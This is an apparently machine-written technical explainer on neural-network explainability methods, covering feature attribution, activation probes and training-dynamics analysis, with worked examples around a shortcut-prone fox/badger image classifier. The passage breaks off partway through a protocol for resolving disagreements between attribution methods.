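# Choosing between explainability methods for deep neural networks: activation snapshots, feature attribution and training-dynamics analysis

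## What can be asked about a trained network

Explainability methods for deep neural networks are techniques for finding out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, or how it came to behave as it does. They are needed because nobody writes the rules of such a network by hand. Developers choose its structure and a training procedure, which then adjusts up to billions of numbers. The trained network may sort photographs or continue a text very well without anyone understanding how it does so. A good score on test data does not show how the network works, since two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, and one of those reasons may no longer hold when the data change.

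Most explainability methods belong to one of three families. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Activation snapshots record what a layer computes in a trained network. Training-dynamics analysis tracks how the network changes as it learns. These methods share much of their mathematics and produce similar-looking scores and pictures, so readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

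### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, describe the arrangement for newcomers: data enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave as a result at the output layer. A network with several hidden layers is "deep". For a given input each unit outputs one number, its *activation*, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. A *weight* is the strength of the connection between two units. To obtain the activation aᵢ of a unit, the computer multiplies each activation aⱼ in the previous layer by the weight wᵢⱼ, sums the products, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a simple function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

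aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ)

With incoming activations of 0.5 and 2.0, weights of 3.0 and −1.0 and a bias of 1.0, the sum is 0.5, and the unit's activation is also 0.5. If the second incoming activation rises to 3.0, the sum falls to −0.5 and the unit's activation is zero.

Introductory drawings often label hidden units "paw" or "fur". Donner and colleagues use such labels too, but warn that they are a fiction, because networks learn patterns that people only afterwards perceive as features, and nobody specifies these patterns in advance. This is largely why a layer is hard to interpret.

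A *forward pass* is one run of the computation from input to output. In training, a *loss* function compares the output with the correct answer and returns a number that is higher the worse the output is. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, follows the forward pass with a *backward pass*, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. A backward pass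 can also compute the derivative of an output with respect to an activation or a pixel, and many explanation methods use these derivatives.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Each run of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step until step 143,000. A *seed* is the random starting point of a run. It determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two seeds give two different networks. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five of the smaller Pythia sizes with nine new seeds each. Overall accuracy varied little between seeds, apart from two outliers among the fifty runs (counting the original five), but individual answers varied more. On two multiple-choice tests,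 the agreement between fully trained models of the same size with different seeds was about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. An explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another trained with a different seed, even when the two score equally well.

### What each family holds fixed

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output on input x with weights θ, and let h(x; θ) be the activations of one of its layers.

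Feature attribution holds the weights and one input fixed. It scores how much each *input feature* (a pixel, a word piece, a column in a table) contributed to a single output number, such as the score for one class. The scores have the same shape as the input, so for images researchers usually display them as a heatmap over the picture. A method may run the network on altered copies of the input, but the scores explain the output for the original.

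An activation snapshot keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs. Researchers choose a set of inputs, run a forward pass for each and record the layer's activations, h(x; θ). A thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units yield a table with a thousand rows and 512 columns. Researchers then have to interpret the table, for instance with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. The result describes the layer over the chosen inputs, and other inputs may give a different result.

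Training-dynamics analysis studies a network as its weights change during training. It compares the network's behaviour, activations or weights across a series of checkpoints θ₀, θ₁, …, θₜ, usually using the same test inputs throughout. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the study of a finished model to anatomy and the study of its formation to embryology. This category also includes *training-data attribution*, which scores each training example by its estimated effect on a later output.

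### A classifier with a shortcut

An imaginary image classifier sorts photographs into foxes and badgers. Its developers collected 10,000 training photographs, half of each animal. A wildlife agency supplied 2,000 of the fox photographs and printed its name as a caption in the lower left corner of each. No badger photograph has a caption. The trained network tells the animals apart partly by their appearance and partly by the caption. Testing it on photographs from the same collection does not expose the problem, because only the fox photographs have captions there too. Relying on the caption is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

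A similar case occurs in real data. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag near the edge. Both classifiers recognised horses with high accuracy. The first, an older type that uses statistical summaries of image patches known as Fisher vectors, relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out lowered its "horse" score considerably, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". The second was a deep network, and cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. A shortcut in the data is therefore a reason to suspect a model, but doesn't show that the model uses it. The deep network did use a different shortcut, recognising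 aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the image borders. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only when they clustered the heatmaps automatically.

Somebody responsible for the fox classifier might ask three things about it:

- Which pixels decided this output? The network has labelled one captioned photograph "fox", and the developer wants to know how much of the score came from the animal and how much from the corner. This is a question for feature attribution.
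- Which layer encodes the caption, and does the network use it? An answer needs snapshots over many photographs with and without captions, followed by an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations to see what happens to the output.
- When, and from which examples, did the network learn the shortcut? The finished weights are only the end point of that story, so the developer needs checkpoints, the training data or both.

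The question about layers assumes that the caption has one place in the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give reason to doubt this. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit, matched to the class, into the upper left corner of small photographs. They divided each of four network designs into six blocks of layers and trained versions in which some blocks learned from marked images and the rest from clean ones. They then compared error rates on clean test images to estimate how much each block contributed to the added error. No single block accounted for all of it. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the mark, while deep layers contributed mostly by losing the features that identify the object on clean images. The blocks' separate contributions generally did not add up to the total, which suggests that interactions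 between layers matter. The pattern also differed considerably between datasets and designs, so it may not hold for the foxes and badgers.

The order in which a network learns features can matter just as much. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks trained on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour reveals the class. The networks learned the colour rapidly at the start of training, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. A developer who looked only at the last checkpoint would not see that order.

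### Present, used and learned

Information is *present* in a layer if somebody can recover it from the activations, and the network *uses* it there if changing it changes the output. A layer can contain information about the caption that the network does not use there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this can happen because activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses.

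Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both presence and use in a vision transformer. This design cuts an image into patches and carries a vector for each patch through the layers, along with one extra vector that gathers evidence for the final answer. They trained the network to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid. They used probes to find where the count was present. To test for use, they copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

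In the last layers, probes read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from patches containing an object, but copying those activations from one image to another did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from such patches, yet copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The count was readable from the extra vector by the middle layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the last layers. This pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The experiment shows that a probe can read information from activations that the network does not use there, and that the network can use information that a probe recovers only weakly. It tested one checkpoint of one network on artificial images, so it does not establish how often either happens.

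In language models too, a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information the probe identifies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work on this by Elazar and colleagues, who removed that information and then measured the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have been using the information even if its behaviour does not change after removal, because a redundant copy elsewhere can preserve the behaviour.

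One can also ask how a network *learned* a behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from why it developed the behaviour at all. Their example is the selective neuron, a unit that activates for one particular class. Such units once seemed a promising place to start interpreting a network. Later studies found that they harm performance, and an analysis of training explained them as a remnant of its early phase. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily have assumed that they helped it perform.

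*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags on the PASCAL horses to an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. This explains how the tags got into the data, but not why one classifier came to rely on them and the other did not.

The question "from which examples" can be asked in two ways. Biderman and colleagues note that some data attribution methods estimate each example's influence as if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate its influence on the particular model that the actual run produced. The two can give different answers because examples seen later in training have more influence. For the fox classifier, the first kind of method identifies the photographs that tend to produce the shortcut in networks of this kind, and the second identifies the photographs that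 produced it in the developer's own network.

### The same techniques, applied to different things

Although the questions differ, the tools overlap. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare methods that score input features, methods that score training examples and methods that score internal components such as units or whole layers. They argue that all of these draw on the same techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. What differs is the thing that receives the score. Applied to the fox classifier, the techniques look like this:

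| Technique | Scoring input features | Scoring training examples | Scoring internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover the caption with a grey patch and compare the "fox" score | Leave one photograph out, retrain and compare the score | Replace one unit's activation and compare the score |
| Gradients | Take the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel | Compare the loss gradient of a training photograph with that of the test photograph | Take the derivative of the score with respect to each activation |
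| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible | Fit one that predicts it from which photographs the training set contains | Fit one that predicts it from which components are switched off |

This resemblance means that the methods share weaknesses. Perturbing one thing at a time misses interactions. If either of two captions in a picture is enough for the network to answer "fox", covering one of them changes little, and so does leaving out one of two near-identical training photographs. Zhang and colleagues also find that all three kinds of method can give different scores when repeated with a different seed. The methods differ enormously, however, in how much computation they need. Covering a patch takes one extra forward pass, whereas leaving out a photograph takes a new training run, so testing every photograph in the fox collection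 would take 10,000 runs.

Zhang and colleagues discuss objections to their scheme. One is that the research communities behind these methods developed separately, with different aims and standards, and perhaps should stay separate. Another is that some methods do not fit the scheme, such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary.

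Their three kinds of attribution also do not match the three families one for one. Scoring internal components means intervening in a network with fixed weights, so it belongs with the tests of whether a network uses the information in a snapshot. Scoring training examples is one branch of training-dynamics analysis. Simply recording activations or comparing a series of checkpoints assigns no scores, so it falls outside the scheme.

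## Scoring the input features behind one prediction

To find out how much the caption contributed to one "fox" label, the developer first has to choose four things:

- The output to explain. The usual choice is the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The difference between the "fox" and "badger" scores is another option, and it can give another answer. A patch of grass that raises both scores equally counts towards the "fox" score but not towards the difference.
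- The unit of input. Larger units, such as patches instead of pixels or sentences instead of word pieces, take less time to test one by one but hide the detail inside them.
- The *baseline*, the reference input against which the method measures contributions, such as a black image.
- The method.

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the choice of attribution method hardly matters. Input feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) relative to a baseline x′, and these contributions add up to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′). In a deep network, the effect of one input feature depends on the others, so a method needs a rule for dividing joint effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions about how to divide them.

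Two small functions show how the rules differ. In both, the input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1:

- f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). This is the case of the picture with two captions, where either one is enough.
- f = x₁ · x₂². Here the output is zero unless both input features are present.

### Methods that use gradients

The simplest score is the plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output would change if input feature i changed slightly. *Gradient times input*, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, also accounts for the feature's size. For a linear model, it gives each feature's exact contribution relative to a zero baseline.

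Both methods give 0 and 0 for min(1, x₁ + x₂), because the sum is already 2 at the input and the function is flat above 1. This problem is called *saturation*. For x₁ · x₂², the derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, so both methods give 1 and 2, although the output rose by only 1 in total.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = average over noise ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

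SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of the input, which removes much of the speckle from image heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the function, but only if the gradients keep their signs rather than being converted to absolute values. SmoothGrad only partly fixes saturation. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it gives each input feature of min(1, x₁ + x₂) a score of about 0.08, because few noisy copies fall below the point where the function flattens.

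Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*, which collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Given a photograph and a black baseline, integrated gradients creates a series of images that brighten step by step from black to the photograph. It computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel in every image, averages each pixel's gradients across the series, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its baseline value. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" used 20 to 300 steps.

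Both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the sum reaches 1 halfway along the path, so each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and each input scores 0.5. For x₁ · x₂², the gradients at (α, α) are α² and 2α², which average to 1/3 and 2/3 over the path.

### Methods that remove parts of the input

*Occlusion* replaces one part of the input with its baseline value and measures the drop in output:

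Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

For min(1, x₁ + x₂), occlusion gives both inputs a score of 0, as the gradient does, but for a different reason. The gradient is 0 because the function is flat near the input. Occlusion takes a large step, but it removes only one of two redundant inputs at a time, and the output falls to 0 only when both are removed. For x₁ · x₂², occlusion gives each input a score of 1 because removing either one reduces the output to 0, so the scores add up to twice the actual change.

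*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, address this by removing input features in combination. Let v(S) be the output when the input features in the set S keep their values and all others take their baseline values. With d input features in total, the Shapley value of input feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The method starts from the baseline, switches the input features on one at a time, and records how much the output rises when feature i is switched on. The score for i is the average of that rise over all possible orders. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), whichever input is switched on first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. For x₁ · x₂², whichever input is switched on second produces the entire rise. Each input therefore scores 0.5 in both functions.

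| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ · x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different results for x₁ · x₂² because they evaluate the function at different points. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together in small steps, and at every step the slope with respect to x₂ is twice the slope with respect to x₁. Shapley values use only the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₁ · x₂² equals x₁ · x₂, so the square doesn't affect them. Neither result is a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of x₁ and x₂ at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, and Shapley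 values split it equally. The researchers call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. If an input feature can only be on or off, intermediate values have no meaning, which is a reason to prefer Shapley values.

Exact Shapley values need the output for all 2ᵈ subsets, which is rarely feasible beyond about 20 input features. *KernelSHAP* estimates them from a sample of subsets. It describes each altered copy of the input by a mask z, with zᵢ = 1 if input feature i keeps its value and 0 if it takes the baseline value. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs on those copies:

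g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

The squared error for a mask that keeps k of the d input features has the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The fit must match the network exactly at the baseline and at the full input. With these weights and all possible masks, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

*LIME* fits the same kind of linear model but gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and usually adds a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. The user chooses how quickly the weight falls off, which affects the scores. If all four masks of min(1, x₁ + x₂) count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives 0.5 and 0.5. As the weight shifts towards copies with little removed, both scores fall towards 0, the score occlusion gives each feature.

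Many of the methods can be described as fitting a simple model to the network near one input. Zhang and colleagues report a proof by Han and colleagues that this holds for eight of them, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME. The eight differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. Someone comparing two heatmaps can therefore ask which changes to the photograph each method used. The plain gradient is based on very small changes to pixels, while KernelSHAP uses photographs with many parts missing.

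### Methods that use the network's layers

*Grad-CAM* is for image networks with convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of grids A¹, A², …, each recording how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the image. Grad-CAM usually takes the last of these layers. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in a grid and averages these gradients into one weight αₖ per grid. The heatmap is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

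Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software then enlarges this map to the size of the photograph. The result is coarse because the last convolutional layer may have only a few positions across the image, and it leaves out evidence against the class. Averaging can also misrepresent what the network computed, because a grid may raise the class's score at one position and lower it at another. A later variant, HiResCAM, omits the averaging for this reason.

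*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. A unit i with relevance Rᵢ passes it to the units j of the previous layer in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaⱼ / (zᵢ + ε) · Rᵢ

Here zᵢ is the sum that unit i received before its ReLU. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The small constant ε limits the relevance passed back when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to only 0.1, so without ε the unit would pass back 30 times and −29 times its own relevance. An ε of 0.1 halves both figures, but it also loses half of the unit's relevance. A common variant, the γ-rule, multiplies the contributions that have positive weights by 1 + γ, which makes heatmaps less noisy.

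### Three properties

Researchers often compare attribution methods by mathematical properties, called *axioms*. Three of them matter most in practice:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′).
- *Linearity*: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same scores, however they compute it.

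| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | no | yes, with signs kept | yes |
| Gradient times input | only for linear functions | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | not in general | only without the penalty | yes |
| Grad-CAM | no | no, because of the final ReLU | depends on the layer |
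| LRP | yes, apart from losses to ε and biases | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |

Most entries in the table follow Sarpong and Commey, who state that all of these methods satisfy linearity. The formulas satisfy it only under the conditions listed in the table. For LRP, completeness means that the scores add up to the output rather than to its change from a chosen baseline.

Sources disagree about whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP violates it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this, while Sarpong and Commey treat LRP's invariance as conditional. A small example supports the conditional view. One network computes ReLU(x₁) and another computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), so both output x₁ when the inputs are zero or positive. At (1, 1), the γ-rule with γ = 1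 gives scores of 1 and 0 for the first network but 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, even though x₂ affects neither output. The basic rule with a negligible ε gives 1 and 0 for both networks. In ReLU networks without biases, that rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which does not depend on the implementation.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the axioms to argue for integrated gradients. Path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, are the only ones that always satisfy the three properties above and also give a score of zero to input features the function ignores. Among single paths, only the straight line used by integrated gradients always gives equal scores to two input features that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, also satisfies these conditions. The axioms therefore narrow the choice but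 leave more than one method, and satisfying them does not establish that a score is useful for finding a shortcut.

### What the baseline decides

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, because x₁ is the same in the baseline and the input. For x₁ · x₂², the same change of baseline changes the scores from 1/3 and 2/3 to 0 and 1. For each function, both pairs of scores are correct, but the first explains the change from having neither input feature, and the second explains the change from having x₁ alone.

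In images, the choice of baseline can hide the feature the developer is looking for. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. If the wildlife agency's caption is black letters on a white strip, all of the caption's attribution goes to the strip. With a white baseline, it all goes to the letters. Both heatmaps satisfy completeness, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the problem.

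Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier or an all-zero vector for text. A developer should check this, since a network trained to recognise only foxes and badgers may well assign a higher probability to one of them when given a black image. Other options are an average image, a blurred copy of the photograph, or many training images, with the scores averaged across them. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a zero baseline with an average one reversed the sign of most scores for the same model and input. They argue that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only if a researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct attribution.

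For the question about the caption, the best baseline may be the same photograph with the caption painted over. All pixels outside the corner are then identical in both images, so they score zero, and the scores in the corner add up to the caption's total effect. However, this baseline can't show how the fox affected the prediction.

When input features are correlated, there is also a choice between two versions of Shapley values. The *interventional* version fills in missing values without regard to the ones present, which can produce inputs that never occur in practice. The *conditional* version fills in values that are plausible given the ones present. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and the network computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂. With a baseline of 0, the interventional version gives x₂ a score of zero. The conditional version gives it half the credit, because knowing x₂ is enough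 to know x₁. The interventional version is the more direct way to find out what a network uses, despite the unrealistic inputs.

### Relevance propagation for transformers

Researchers designed LRP for networks made of simple layers. Transformers, which include most language models, also use *attention*, in which each position in a text receives a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. The network computes both the weights and the vectors from the input. AttnLRP, published in 2024, added rules for attention. Where attention weights are multiplied by vectors, it gives half of the relevance to each. Another rule covers the softmax function, which makes the weights sum to one. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers should also attribute relevance to the positions of tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026)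 applies the AttnLRP rules to make models that process images and text less likely to invent things.

LRP was harder to use because each new architecture needed its own code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) present DynamicLRP in *Always Keep Your Promises*. It attaches rules to 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. But deep-learning software stores only the values it needs for gradients. The gradient of a + b does not depend on a or b, so the software discards both, even though LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the step.

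DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. This shows that the method runs on these models, but doesn't show that its scores are right. To test the scores, Lee and Millan Arias erased parts of images, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two output curves. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and the existing AttnLRP software both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for a random order. The tie is expected because they had set DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and the standard LRP software 1.69.

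### Models that generate many tokens

A language model generates one *token* (a word or word piece) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens already generated. This changes attribution in two ways.

The output to explain may now be a sentence or a whole answer. The usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the chosen tokens, with the text held fixed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum for spans of text. Its computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of tokens to explain.

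Each token a model generates is also an input to the tokens that follow. Suppose a model reads a problem, writes a reasoning step and then gives an answer based on that step. A method that scores only the prompt's direct effect on the answer will miss the prompt sentences that influenced the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to follow these indirect effects, called CAGE. It works on top of an existing method such as integrated gradients or occlusion:

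1. Score the effect of every earlier sentence, from the prompt or the model's own text, on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Add up the influence along all paths: A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Select the rows for the sentences to be explained, add them up and read off the scores of the prompt sentences.

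Suppose an answer draws 0.8 of its influence from a reasoning sentence and 0.2 from the second prompt sentence. The reasoning sentence draws 0.9 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. Direct scoring gives the first prompt sentence 0 and the second 0.2. CAGE gives the first 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They used three datasets: Facts, in which the model had to list some of the facts in the prompt; Math, which contained word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in; and MorehopQA, which contained questions that need several steps of reasoning. To measure *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation predicts the model's behavior under interventions, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores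 and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell.

CAGE did better than direct scoring in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts, for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and 16% on Math, for all four models. The size of the gain varied widely. With occlusion on MorehopQA, the area under the curve for Qwen 3 8B (lower is better) fell from 0.305 to 0.230. In a comparison on Facts with another method, the area fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. The average gain of up to 40% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a separate test of how evenly the scores covered the relevant sentences in Math, in which CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

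CAGE makes the strong assumption that influence flows through the text in fixed proportions, and Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. CAGE also discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each token's score. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with chosen tokens masked, then compares the log-probability of the same response in the two runs. It divides the difference among those tokens by working backwards through the network, using the actual change at each operation instead of a gradient. The scores add up to the measured difference, so a user can sum them over a sentence or passage. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace performed best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On the other three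 it lost to FlashTrace, a faster method from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) that also follows influence through the model's reasoning.

DeltaTrace's scores can differ between networks that compute the same function, such as x₁ · x₂². When two factors of a product both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. If a network squares x₂ first and then multiplies by x₁, each feature scores 1/2. If it multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₂ again, x₁ scores 1/4 and x₂ scores 3/4.

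Other methods apply the same idea to written reasoning and conversations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores the parts of a model's written reasoning without access to the model's internals. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the turns of a conversation with an AI agent, including the agent's tool results.

For models that answer questions about images, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods tend to rank words above image patches even when the answer depends on the image. This matters for the captioned photograph. In one example from the paper, the answer depended on an officer's cap, which direct scoring ranked 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

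Yuan and colleagues also rescale the scores, because adding up paths does not make image scores comparable with text scores. They mask the image, then the text, then both, and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are D_image, D_text and D_both, the image's share of the credit is its Shapley value, ½(D_image + D_both − D_text). Across six benchmarks, their full method improved on existing ones when image patches and words were ranked together. Someone checking such a model for the caption shortcut should also rank the image patches separately, since a low place in a joint ranking may only mean that the method is biased towards words.

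## Deciding whether attribution scores answer the question

Suppose the developer of the fox classifier uses two methods to explain its prediction for one captioned photograph. Integrated gradients assigns most of the score to the caption, and Grad-CAM assigns most of it to the fox's head. Both programs ran without an error, and neither heatmap is a reason to distrust the other.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. 22 of them said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They expected the methods to agree on which input features matter most, in what order, and whether each one raises or lowers the output. They did not expect the scores themselves to match, and 24 of them thought that scores from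 different methods were not directly comparable.

The researchers turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest is *feature agreement*, the share of the top k input features that explanations A and B have in common:

Feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

*Rank agreement* counts a shared input feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method's top three features are age, prior offences and sex, and another's are prior offences, age and race, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Two other measures also compare the signs of the scores, and the last two compare the order of input features the user picks.

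Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. They used enough samples for the scores to settle, so sampling noise explains little of what they found:

- For a network trained on criminal records with seven columns, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Across these two pairs, the methods disagreed strongly.
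- For a news classifier, they compared the top 11 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same ready-made image regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people said which of several conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide, because somebody who expects the network to use the fox will prefer the heatmap that misses the caption. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own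 work, seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Methods that compute different quantities

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these methods were never meant to agree. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, path, way of altering inputs and definition of a missing input feature.

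For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 2), the plain gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 0.3 and 2. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, but both results are exact. The gradient measures how much the output would change per unit of each feature, and gradient times input measures how much each feature has contributed relative to zero. The results for the criminal records fit this distinction, since the two methods that measure slopes agreed with each other, and so did the two that measure contributions.

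Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units of input.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing input feature.
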